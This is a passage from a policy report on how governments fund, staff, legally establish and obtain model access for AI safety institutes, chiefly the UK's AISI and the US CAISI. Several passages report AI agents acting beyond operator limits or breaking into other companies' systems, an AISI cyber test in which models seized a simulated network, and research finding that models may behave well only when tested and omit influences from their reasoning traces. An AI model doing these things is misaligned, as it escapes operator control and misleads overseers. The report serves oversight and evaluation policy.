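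AISI does all three, and it also has more than £15 million to grant to outside researchers. A remit this broad can overlap with those of other bodies. In 2025 an MP asked how AISI's remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) answered, in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, that AISI was there to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them. Some overlap may be worth funding. Iyer reports that Araujo and colleagues thought duplication was not always bad, because established international organisations can be too slow for this subject.

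Japan chose an institute that mainly coordinates. The Centre for Future Generations lists the institute's work as designing evaluations, researching possible standards and coordinating internationally. Its staff work with several ministries on common guidance, and in September 2024 they published guides to evaluation and to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. This approach suits Japan because different ministries already oversee different uses of AI. It costs less than a large testing team, but the government will be able to say less about a powerful foreign model in the week before its release.

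Canada's institute mainly funds research. In 2024, before Canada's institute opened, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* suggested that Canada might combine research with regulation, because the AI bill then before its parliament resembled the EU's law. The bill lapsed in January 2025. The institute supports academic projects through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and government-directed projects through the National Research Council. Academics can work on long-term problems and publish freely, which a security institute often cannot do. However, academics working on multi-year grants are not much help to a minister who needs advice within days.

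A country with no large developers of its own would probably get more from a small budget by funding research or coordination than by funding testing. Testing makes more sense where an institute can get models early and has enough staff to finish testing them before they are out of date.

### How many evaluators a remit needs

An example with invented numbers shows how the remit determines the size of the testing team. Suppose an institute wants to test 12 model releases a quarter in 4 risk areas, and that each area takes 3 person-weeks per model:

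12 × 4 × 3 = 144 person-weeks

A quarter has 13 weeks, so the work would fill the time of about 11 full-time evaluators (144 / 13 ≈ 11.1).

That figure is too low because it assumes that staff take no holiday and do no other work. AISI gives its staff at least 25 days' leave and 8 public holidays. With that allowance, each person works a little over 11 weeks a quarter, and the institute needs about 13 people. If they also spend a third of their time building new tests, it needs about 19.

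Releases don't arrive evenly either. Each model in the example takes 12 person-weeks to test. If three developers release models at about the same time and each allows two weeks for testing, the institute needs 18 people with no other duties to do 36 person-weeks of work in that time. Staff also specialise, so an expert on viruses can't usually take over when the cyber team is busy. A manager who plans for the average quarter will have to turn down tests in the busiest weeks, which are likely to be the weeks ministers care about most.

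By the same calculation, adding a fifth risk area, such as bias, would take 36 person-weeks a quarter, or about three evaluators. That is a small share of an institute with more than 100 technical staff, so the shortage of experts is a weak argument for AISI's decision to leave out bias, though it would be a much better one for an institute of 20 people. AISI's managers might still prefer to avoid the political trouble.

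By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models in about two years, according to Beaumont, or roughly four a quarter. At the example's three person-weeks for each of four areas, that would occupy only about four people. So either a serious test takes much longer than the example assumes or most of AISI's technical staff are doing research, and probably both are true. Testing time also varies a lot by task. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, and his colleagues needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT, the New York Times reports. Deciding whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus may require a laboratory study that lasts months.

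### Budgets on a yearly basis

Governments often announce an institute's funding as a total for several years, which makes institutes hard to compare. The New York Times, for example, gives £360 million (about $480 million) of UK government money for AISI alongside the roughly $10 million that CAISI was to receive in 2026. Because the British figure covers several years, AISI's annual funding is about six times CAISI's, rather than 48 times.

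AISI began with £100 million, which the government promised to the original taskforce in 2023. This was start-up money with no clear end date, so a yearly budget can't be calculated from it. The Centre for Future Generations reports that ministers also promised to keep annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030.

In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this is part of a £2 billion allocation for the government's AI plan. DSIT's annual report includes the same sum in a research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year. Neither body explains the difference, which may come from uneven spending across the four years or from money outside the research budget.

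The Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to AISI's funding in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards. It gives a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute's money but no period for AISI's. If AISI receives the £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, its average budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Over four years, starting with the current one, it would rise to £90 million. Until the Treasury publishes the period, there is no basis for quoting £120 million as an annual increase.

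CAISI has about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that finances government IT projects. The New York Times gives a figure of $10 million, probably because it leaves out the loan. A third of the centre's budget is borrowed and temporary, which makes it difficult to offer long-term jobs. Members of Congress have proposed larger amounts in bills that had not become law by July.

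The table converts pounds to dollars at about $1.34 to the pound, the October 2026 rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

| Body and period | Amount announced | Average per year | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024–25 | $10m for one year | $10m | $10m |
| CAISI, 2026 | $10m, plus half of a two-year $10m loan | $15m | $15m |
| AISI, own figure in 2026 | £66m per financial year | £66m | $88m |
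| AISI, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240m over four years | £60m | $80m |
| AISI, addition of October 2026 | £120m, period not stated | £40m if over three years | $54m |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, from 2024 | C$50m over five years | C$10m | About $7m |

The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million in set-up money, which also had to cover work on regulation. Singapore's institute grew out of a centre with a grant of S$50 million. Neither sum is an annual budget. The Centre for Future Generations could not establish what Japan spends.

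The New York Times reports that AISI has roughly 100 employees, while DSIT and AISI both claim more than 100 technical staff, a figure that excludes policy and operations staff. Transformer estimates that AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, so CAISI probably has a few dozen. AISI therefore has about twice as much money per person as CAISI, but this doesn't mean it pays its staff twice as much, because the budget also covers grants and other research costs. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, which would be expensive to rent.

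All of these budgets are tiny compared with the companies' budgets. CNA reports that Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year. AISI's annual budget is less than 1% of that. An institute can examine a few dangerous capabilities well, but it can't repeat all of a developer's testing.

### Pay, recruitment and the revolving door

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a job notice for technical specialists. It exceeds normal civil service pay by adding a technical allowance to each base salary. At the top level, a £70,395 allowance nearly doubles the £74,605 base. The institute pays a 28.97% pension contribution only on the base, so raising the allowance costs it less than raising the base by the same amount.

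Salaries are also a modest part of the budget. A person at the top level costs about £167,000 a year, including the pension contribution but not payroll taxes. A hundred of them would cost about £17 million, or a quarter of AISI's £66 million budget, and most staff earn less. A government that can afford an institute can usually afford to pay its evaluators well. The obstacle is more likely to be a pay scale designed for other officials, and ministers should agree an exemption from it before they begin to recruit.

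AISI still can't match the companies' pay. The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages. They seem to come for the public purpose and for access to unreleased models, both of which a hostile or indifferent government could take away. The newspaper also reports that some call their time there a government "tour of duty", which implies that they will leave. An institute that loses its best people every two or three years needs good written records and more than one person who understands each test.

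How fast an institute hires doesn't depend on money alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, counted the days from the appointment of each body's first leaders. The UK taskforce published a progress report after 81 days, by which time it had hired people with a combined 50 years' experience at leading AI companies. The US institute took 74 days to appoint Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. After 104 days the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist, although it had far more money than the US institute. The think tank suspects that a new body can move faster than one assembled from existing offices. This seems likely, but the comparison covers only three bodies, and the AI Office was also preparing to enforce a law.

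Many of the institutes' senior staff come from the companies they test. Two examples at AISI are Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people know how developers work and which questions a company would rather not answer, but they may also have friends, shares or job prospects at those companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic soon after she left the government in early 2025. Nothing suggests that she acted improperly, but moves like this give critics a reason to doubt an institute's independence.

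Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. According to the New York Times, the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so selling may have cost him a great deal of money. An institute should not rely on people being this scrupulous. It can require staff to sell shares in developers, keep recent recruits away from tests of their former employer, and set a waiting period before senior staff join a company they have evaluated. A long waiting period will put off some good candidates, particularly those who want only a two-year post.

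In the United States, experience at a developer has also become a political liability. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI in April 2026. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His removal has presumably worried candidates from other companies too, and higher salaries would not reassure them.

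### Whether money buys influence

The claim that a richer institute has more influence fits the UK and the US quite well. The UK's AISI has much more money than the US's CAISI, and Transformer judges that it has more influence across its own government. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models mention several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the US government restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

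An institute with more money can plausibly gain influence by hiring better evaluators, who find faults that a developer's own staff have missed and so give the developer a reason to come back. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling Parliament in June 2026 that AISI got early access to models because developers respected it. Neither the developers nor the minister is neutral, because companies like to flatter a government partner and ministers like to praise their own institutes. If they are right, though, money matters mainly because it lets an institute hire skilled people.

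The two countries also differ in ways unrelated to money. Rishi Sunak created the British institute as prime minister and took a personal interest in it, and Leung has advised Sunak's successors. In Washington, the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders were competing for the president's attention over the Anthropic models, and CAISI would have struggled to get his attention even with $88 million. The US government also has technical experts at the National Security Agency and other large agencies, so its leaders need a small civilian centre less than British ministers need AISI.

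Influence can also attract money. A minister is likely to increase an institute's budget if they value its advice or if their supporters in industry ask for the increase. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says the trade body had asked for more AISI funding before the Chancellor announced the £120 million. AISI was already well known by then. Comparing its budget and influence at the end of 2026 would show that both were high, but not which came first.

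Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. AISI has more money, stronger political backing, an earlier start and fewer rivals inside government, and any of these would be expected to give it more influence. To isolate the effect of money, a researcher would need institutes with similar political support but different budgets, or one institute whose budget changed while little else did. The researcher would also need a better measure of influence than how often people mention the institute.

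CAISI's yearly funding rose by half between 2024–25 and 2026, yet in 2026 the White House removed its new leader and stopped its reports. More money evidently does not protect an institute from a government that doesn't want to hear from it. We can learn little from this about what the money would do under a friendlier government. AISI's extra £120 million won't show whether funding increases influence either, because it arrives just as the prime minister has taken personal charge of AI policy, and any gain in the institute's influence could come from him.

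## Giving the institute a legal basis and a place among other agencies

The White House was able to replace CAISI's head, despite the centre's extra money, because no American law requires the centre to exist or limits who may dismiss its director. AISI has no statutory basis either, but ministers listen to it. A government drafting a law for its institute therefore needs to know which of CAISI's problems a law would have prevented.

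### Executive decision or statute

Governments usually create institutes by executive decision because this is quick. The UK had a permanent institute about seven months after it announced the original taskforce, which would have been difficult if Parliament had needed to pass an act first. The executive can revise that decision just as quickly. ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from an American advocacy group, records that Lutnick transformed and renamed the US institute by announcing it.

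The centre's latest name came from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the order applies only to "non-statutory" documents, so a name that Congress had written into an act would probably have remained in law. The president and his staff have had the same freedom over the centre's leadership and reports, which matter more than its name.

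| Question | Institute created by executive decision | Institute created by statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who can abolish it? | The minister or president in charge | The legislature |
| Who chooses and dismisses its head? | The minister or president in charge, or their staff | The same people, unless the act sets a term or requires someone else's consent |
| Who can stop it publishing? | Its superiors | Its superiors, unless the act orders publication |
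| Who can ignore it? | Everyone | Everyone, unless the act requires them to consult it or reply |

Passing a statute always changes the first answer, but the others depend on clauses that the drafters have to add. The statute governing the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, has several such clauses. The office must publish its forecasts, and the Chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair.

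Even the protection that a statute gives against abolition has limits. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, although Congress had given it a basis in law in 1998. A government that controls an agency's staff and offices can do a lot of damage before a court intervenes.

A statute is also hard to amend. A law passed in 2023 might have described the risks of chatbots in detail and missed the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Legislators can reduce this problem by using the act to establish the institute and set its leadership and publication duties, while letting its managers revise the list of risks. A government should probably start with an executive decision and legislate within a few years, while it still supports the institute.

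### Burns, the missing web page and the halt to reports

The centre's difficult year began in April, when Collin Burns lost the director's job. The fullest account comes from the Washington Post, which relied on unnamed sources. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Post as reporting that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic.

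The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported for the conservative Daily Signal that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official thanked him and said it had decided to go in another direction. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had properly started. Nobody seems to have accused him of doing the job badly, and under either account the officials did not need to give a reason.

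His replacement, Chris Fall, was well qualified. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, and had spent years in naval research. The White House may have wanted to keep out anyone connected with Anthropic, but not to weaken the centre.

On 5 May NIST announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the section describing them from its website later that month without explanation, though no other outlet appears to have confirmed this. The removal doesn't show that the agreements ended, and in November NIST still listed making voluntary agreements among the centre's tasks. But no law requires the department to publish the agreements, so the public can't easily check whether they are still in force.

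The halt to published assessments came in June. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an online log of government actions, says that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, ordered it while the government was implementing the 2 June executive order on AI security. The log, a secondary source, also says that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, but Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the centre had *completed* more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. The public had therefore seen far fewer than 40 even before the halt.

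The halt was also partial. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the date the log gives for the order, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* lists an assessment of that model among CAISI's published work. In August Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI may have kept publishing technical results for Chinese models but dropped the political measures it had used on DeepSeek in 2025, which would explain both the assessment and Khanna's complaint. The administration has not confirmed this.

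Some Republicans wanted more from the centre too. In a June letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) praised its research and argued that such work would become more important. He sent copies to the treasury, commerce and homeland security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). These were roughly the people making decisions about AI in Washington at the time.

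### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department used its export-control powers, which let it restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic took the models offline.

PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* traces the alarm over Fable 5 to findings from outside the government, by Amazon researchers, about what the model could do. Anthropic replied that other models, some of them open, could do the same. A reporter told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the Amazon findings thought the government had overreacted.

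CAISI could help determine whether Fable 5 offered attackers anything they could not already get, by giving the same tasks to several models and comparing the results. It seems to have tested the model only days before. Yet the officials who decided what to do were mostly political. Transformer, citing Politico, lists those who discussed the White House's first response to Mythos: Cairncross, the treasury and commerce secretaries, the under secretary who runs export controls and three White House aides. Fall is not on the list, but he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

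Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the breakdown partly to poor personal relations between officials and company executives, although a White House official told the outlet that the administration's "hands were tied". If these relations mattered as much as Axios suggests, a better technical report might not have changed the decision.

CAISI probably contributed more to ending the restrictions than to imposing them. Financial Express repeats a Politico report that Fall was behind talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. Lutnick lifted the ban after nearly three weeks and said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. But Transformer reports that the pressure to reopen access came from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) explains that Wiles,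 who did not usually handle AI policy, was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Bessent could raise such worries with her directly, while Fall ran a small centre within an agency that was itself part of a department.

The administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Transformer judges that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both steps. The evidence is weaker than for the Anthropic models, because the outlet is sympathetic to a stronger CAISI and gives little detail on this case.

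The department that houses CAISI also had the power to restrict Anthropic's exports. The testers and the officials with legal authority both answered to Lutnick, who could have asked for CAISI's assessment before he signed the order but was not obliged to. Sharing a department with the decision-makers does not by itself give an institute influence over a binding decision.

### CAISI since July 2026

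In early July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate how federal agencies report software vulnerabilities. According to NDTV, the Commerce Department took part, but CAISI was not on the list of participants. Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over CAISI, the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Neither he nor the administration appears to have given a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

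On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure firms, consumers and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the other members Trump named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. He named nobody from NIST or the Commerce Department. Clayton has called AI a national security issue and rejected a pause in its development.

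Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the force's charter gives members 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in dealing with them. They will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing legal authority. They answer to Trump and Wiles. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

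CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, had already published guidance on incidents with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits set by its operator. An example would be an agent that hacks into another company during a test. The guidance also asks developers to share information on such incidents, and on near misses, with CAISSI and an NSA centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

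This gives CAISSI a defined role in incident reporting, though only for companies that choose to report. Clayton's group could recommend strengthening that role or giving it to another agency.

According to AP, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not name. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force. CAISSI may now work for the force in practice, but AP's account doesn't establish that. AP's sources stayed anonymous because they feared repercussions for current staff.

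AP reports that critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to Trump will bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. Informal reporting deserves particular suspicion because it leaves few documents, whereas a formal order to change a finding would give Congress a document to request. AP calls CAISSI an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but its staff could not point to any law that makes them independent.

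### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations. In November 2024, the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the US AI Safety Institute, to bring in agencies with classified knowledge. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included the NSA and ten national laboratories.

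For example, the taskforce lets the centre borrow a weapons scientist from a national laboratory to check a model's answers about nuclear material. Edwards reports that CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow evaluators from several agencies to take part through TRAINS and to test models in classified settings. Developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, because the evaluators want to know what the model can do without them.

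The taskforce gives CAISI expertise but no authority over the other members. The NSA could come to rely less on CAISI, because it has its own Super Intelligence Security Center and its director already decides which models need early government access. If an institute chairs a group of larger agencies but has no task that only it can do, those agencies may eventually do the work without it.

Government purchasing might provide such a task. NIST's news pages list an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models for a shared government AI platform. A company can ignore CAISI's advice more easily than the demands of a customer as large as the federal government. The government has not made public how often CAISI's results have changed a purchase.

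### AISI's routes into government

AISI also depends on other agencies, but its links to them are closer. Its most important partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The two are planning together for incidents caused by AI agents because these could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which both bodies issued with two departments. AISI understands how agents behave, and the NCSC already helps organisations recover from cyberattacks.

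In the same announcement, the government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the risk of AI systems escaping human oversight, and would look at how organisations could report near misses. Regulators would enforce any resulting duties through the cyber regime. AISI could influence the rules without powers of its own, because its staff could advise the officials who write them. Nobody has shown which parts of the proposal came from AISI.

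Personal connections help too. Before Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair, she was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. Someone in both jobs can explain a worrying test result to the prime minister without first persuading a minister to pass it on. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to be AISI's interim director, as Transformer first reported. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so he already knew one of the institute's main partners.

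AISI also benefits from being in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. NIST, by comparison, mainly works on measurement and standards, and its staff do not usually advise a president during a crisis.

None of this has a firm legal basis. A new prime minister could choose another adviser, move AISI again or stop its publications without asking Parliament. Leung's two jobs are also a risk for the institute, because an official who advises the prime minister on policy may find it awkward to publish evidence that the policy is failing. So far the government has treated AISI's public warnings as useful, and Burnham asked the directors to publish theirs. The White House also brought CAISI closer, but CAISI's reports on American models remained unpublished. An institute close to a leader can therefore be open or secretive, depending on what the leader chooses.

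### The bills to write CAISI into law

Members of Congress have made three main proposals. The budget figures in these proposals are authorisations, which allow spending up to a set amount. Congress still has to provide the money in a separate appropriation.

| Proposal | Money authorised | Place of the centre | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | $20m a year, 2027 to 2032 | Stays in NIST; orders a study of moving it | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
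| Great American AI Act, draft (Obernolte and Trahan) | $100m | Leaves NIST, stays in the Commerce Department | Discussion draft, not introduced by July 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act (Lieu) | $10m for 2027 | Stays in NIST | Introduced in spring 2026 |

**The AI Security and Innovation Act** has advanced furthest. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the abbreviation CAISI. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise that to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

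Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that caps funding in bills. The cap for CAISI was $20 million at the time. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher sum but did not want to endanger the bill. A budget of $20 million would give CAISI less than a quarter of what AISI has each year, while $100 million would give it slightly more than AISI has.

The bill also requires a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, either for another Commerce office or to become a separate agency within the department. Transformer's sources say some committee members have considered moving it outside Commerce. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and nuclear expertise, the State Department has diplomatic expertise, and the defence department has expertise in military uses. The main argument for leaving Commerce is that promoting an industry conflicts with testing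 its products. But NIST has a long reputation for careful, neutral measurement, and CAISI would lose some of that reputation if it moved to the defence department, which buys weapons.

**The draft Great American AI Act** goes further and would have CAISI license private auditors of AI models. It would also override many state AI laws, which tied the proposal to protect a small testing centre to one of the most divisive questions in American AI policy. Most Democrats opposed the override. Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, then tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

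The **American Leadership in AI Act** is a collection of earlier AI proposals from Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The published text (Lieu, 2026) tells the director of NIST to establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress could leave it without money. The section expires six years after enactment. The centre would have no enforcement powers and could not require companies to share anything. No government agency could use what a company gave the centre to regulate that company. That restriction might make developers more willing to cooperate, but would also stop a regulator from acting on the most useful evidence CAISI had.

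### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The old Congress continues until early January, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The AI Security and Innovation Act's last publicly known step was the June committee vote, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

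One possible shortcut is the large defence bill that Congress passes at the end of most years, to which members attach other measures. Congress enacted the main existing federal law on AI research that way, and Lieu's bill would amend that law. In November most of the public effort on this year's defence bill concerned exports of AI chips to China, and CAISI does not appear in Lau and colleagues' account of those negotiations.

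The new Congress will probably be more interested in AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Obernolte's support had helped CAISI by making the centre a bipartisan cause.

Trump could still veto a bill. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so Democrats would need the support of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a modest bill could win that support. A bill that forbids the White House to interfere with CAISI's reports would help the centre more but would be much harder to pass.

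### What the clauses would have changed

Lieu's bill would make the director of NIST "or appropriate designee" head of the centre, with no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Had it been law in 2026, the White House could still have had Burns removed. Raman has run both NIST and CAISI since July, an arrangement the bill would make the default.

The bill would also do little about the halt to reports. The director would have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success, but would have no duty to publish test results or send them to the committees. A scientific integrity clause would give staff and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of the rules against suppressing federal research, which would have helped an evaluator who thought officials were hiding a finding. But the White House could answer that the results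 were classified, as the June executive order requires for some cyber tests.

Congress could write stronger clauses, such as one giving the head of CAISI a five-year term and letting the president dismiss them only for misconduct. That would have made the head's position more secure than Burns's was. Courts might object, since the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. But that official could write rules and fine companies, and a court might be more willing to protect a director who only runs tests. Congress could also require CAISI to publish each assessment within a set period and send any classified part to the relevant committees.

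It is harder to stop a government from ignoring its institute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department knew about CAISI and had access to its evaluators, and a statutory basis alone would not have made Lutnick or Wiles consult them. A law can require an official to consult an institute before restricting a model, but a busy official can meet that duty with a short phone call after they have already decided.

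The most practical remedy is to require a written reply. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must answer each one addressed to the department within 90 days and say whether it will be carried out. Similarly, UK ministers must respond in Parliament to the Climate Change Committee's yearly progress reports. Congress also took the safety board out of the transportation department in the 1970s, because investigators might have to criticise the officials in charge.

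For an AI safety institute, such a clause might require the Commerce Department to publish its reasons within 30 days whenever it restricts or releases a model against CAISI's advice. The clause would have applied to the Anthropic decision only if CAISI had given formal advice, so the act would also need to let CAISI offer advice without being asked. The department could still reject that advice for bad reasons, but members of Congress could read those reasons and question them.

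## Getting access to models

A requirement to respond to an institute's advice is of little use if the institute has never examined the model. AISI and CAISI get access to unreleased models only through voluntary agreements. In September 2026, AISI learned that a foreign government can ask a developer to withhold a model.

### What each kind of access shows

An institute can test a released model without a special agreement, through the website or paid API that customers use. But the results come too late to affect the release, and they are hard to interpret. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the institute learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. To find that out, the institute needs a version of the model without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

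| What the tester gets | What it can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats an ordinary user | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Pre-release model with safeguards | Whether the safeguards hold, while the developer can still repair them | Whether the released version will behave the same way |
| Model with reduced or no safeguards | What the model is capable of | How much of that an ordinary user could reach |
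| Reasoning traces | How the model reached an answer | Whether the trace includes everything that affected the answer |
| Training information | Whether the model had already seen the test questions | Whether the developer has left anything out |
| Weights | What the model can do after further training, and some of what happens inside it | How the company will deploy it |

AISI's latest large cyber test used two OpenAI models without their usual safeguards. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company, and told the models to take control of its most protected part. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Newspapers mostly reported just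 over five hours, which seems to be the time of a single fast run.

These results are good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of danger to a real company, because the network had no human defenders, one standard protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Yet AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software tools or a human helper might get more out of the models, though a well-defended company might still stop them. To judge the risk to the public, an institute has to test a model both without safeguards, to see what it can do, and with them, to see how much of that an attacker could use.

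Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can show testers that a model guessed or that it recognized it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when tested, its results will mislead anyone who relies on them. But traces are incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. Testers can therefore treat a suspicious trace as useful evidence of a problem, but they can't rely on a clean trace to rule one out.

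Training information includes the data, the training methods and the developer's own test results. An institute can use it to check whether its test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. When the testing period is short, evaluators can also use it to skip what the developer has already tested thoroughly.

Evaluators can test a model most thoroughly when they have its weights. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only send requests to a model will miss faults that they could find with the weights. With the weights, an evaluator can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to defeat a safeguard, or train the model a little further to bring out a skill it was not showing. But anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer, so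 a company has good reason not to send a copy to a government office. One compromise is to run the institute's tests on the developer's computers. Edwards reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

An institute with little bargaining power should probably ask first for access to a pre-release model without safeguards. It can't properly measure dangerous capabilities any other way, and the developer can grant this access without handing over its most valuable property.

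### The terms of an agreement

Developers were asking about terms within months of the Bletchley summit. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that they wanted AISI to explain which tests it would run, how long these would take and what feedback they would get. A written agreement should settle at least these points:

- when the institute receives the model, and for how long
- which version it receives, and what the developer must do if that version changes
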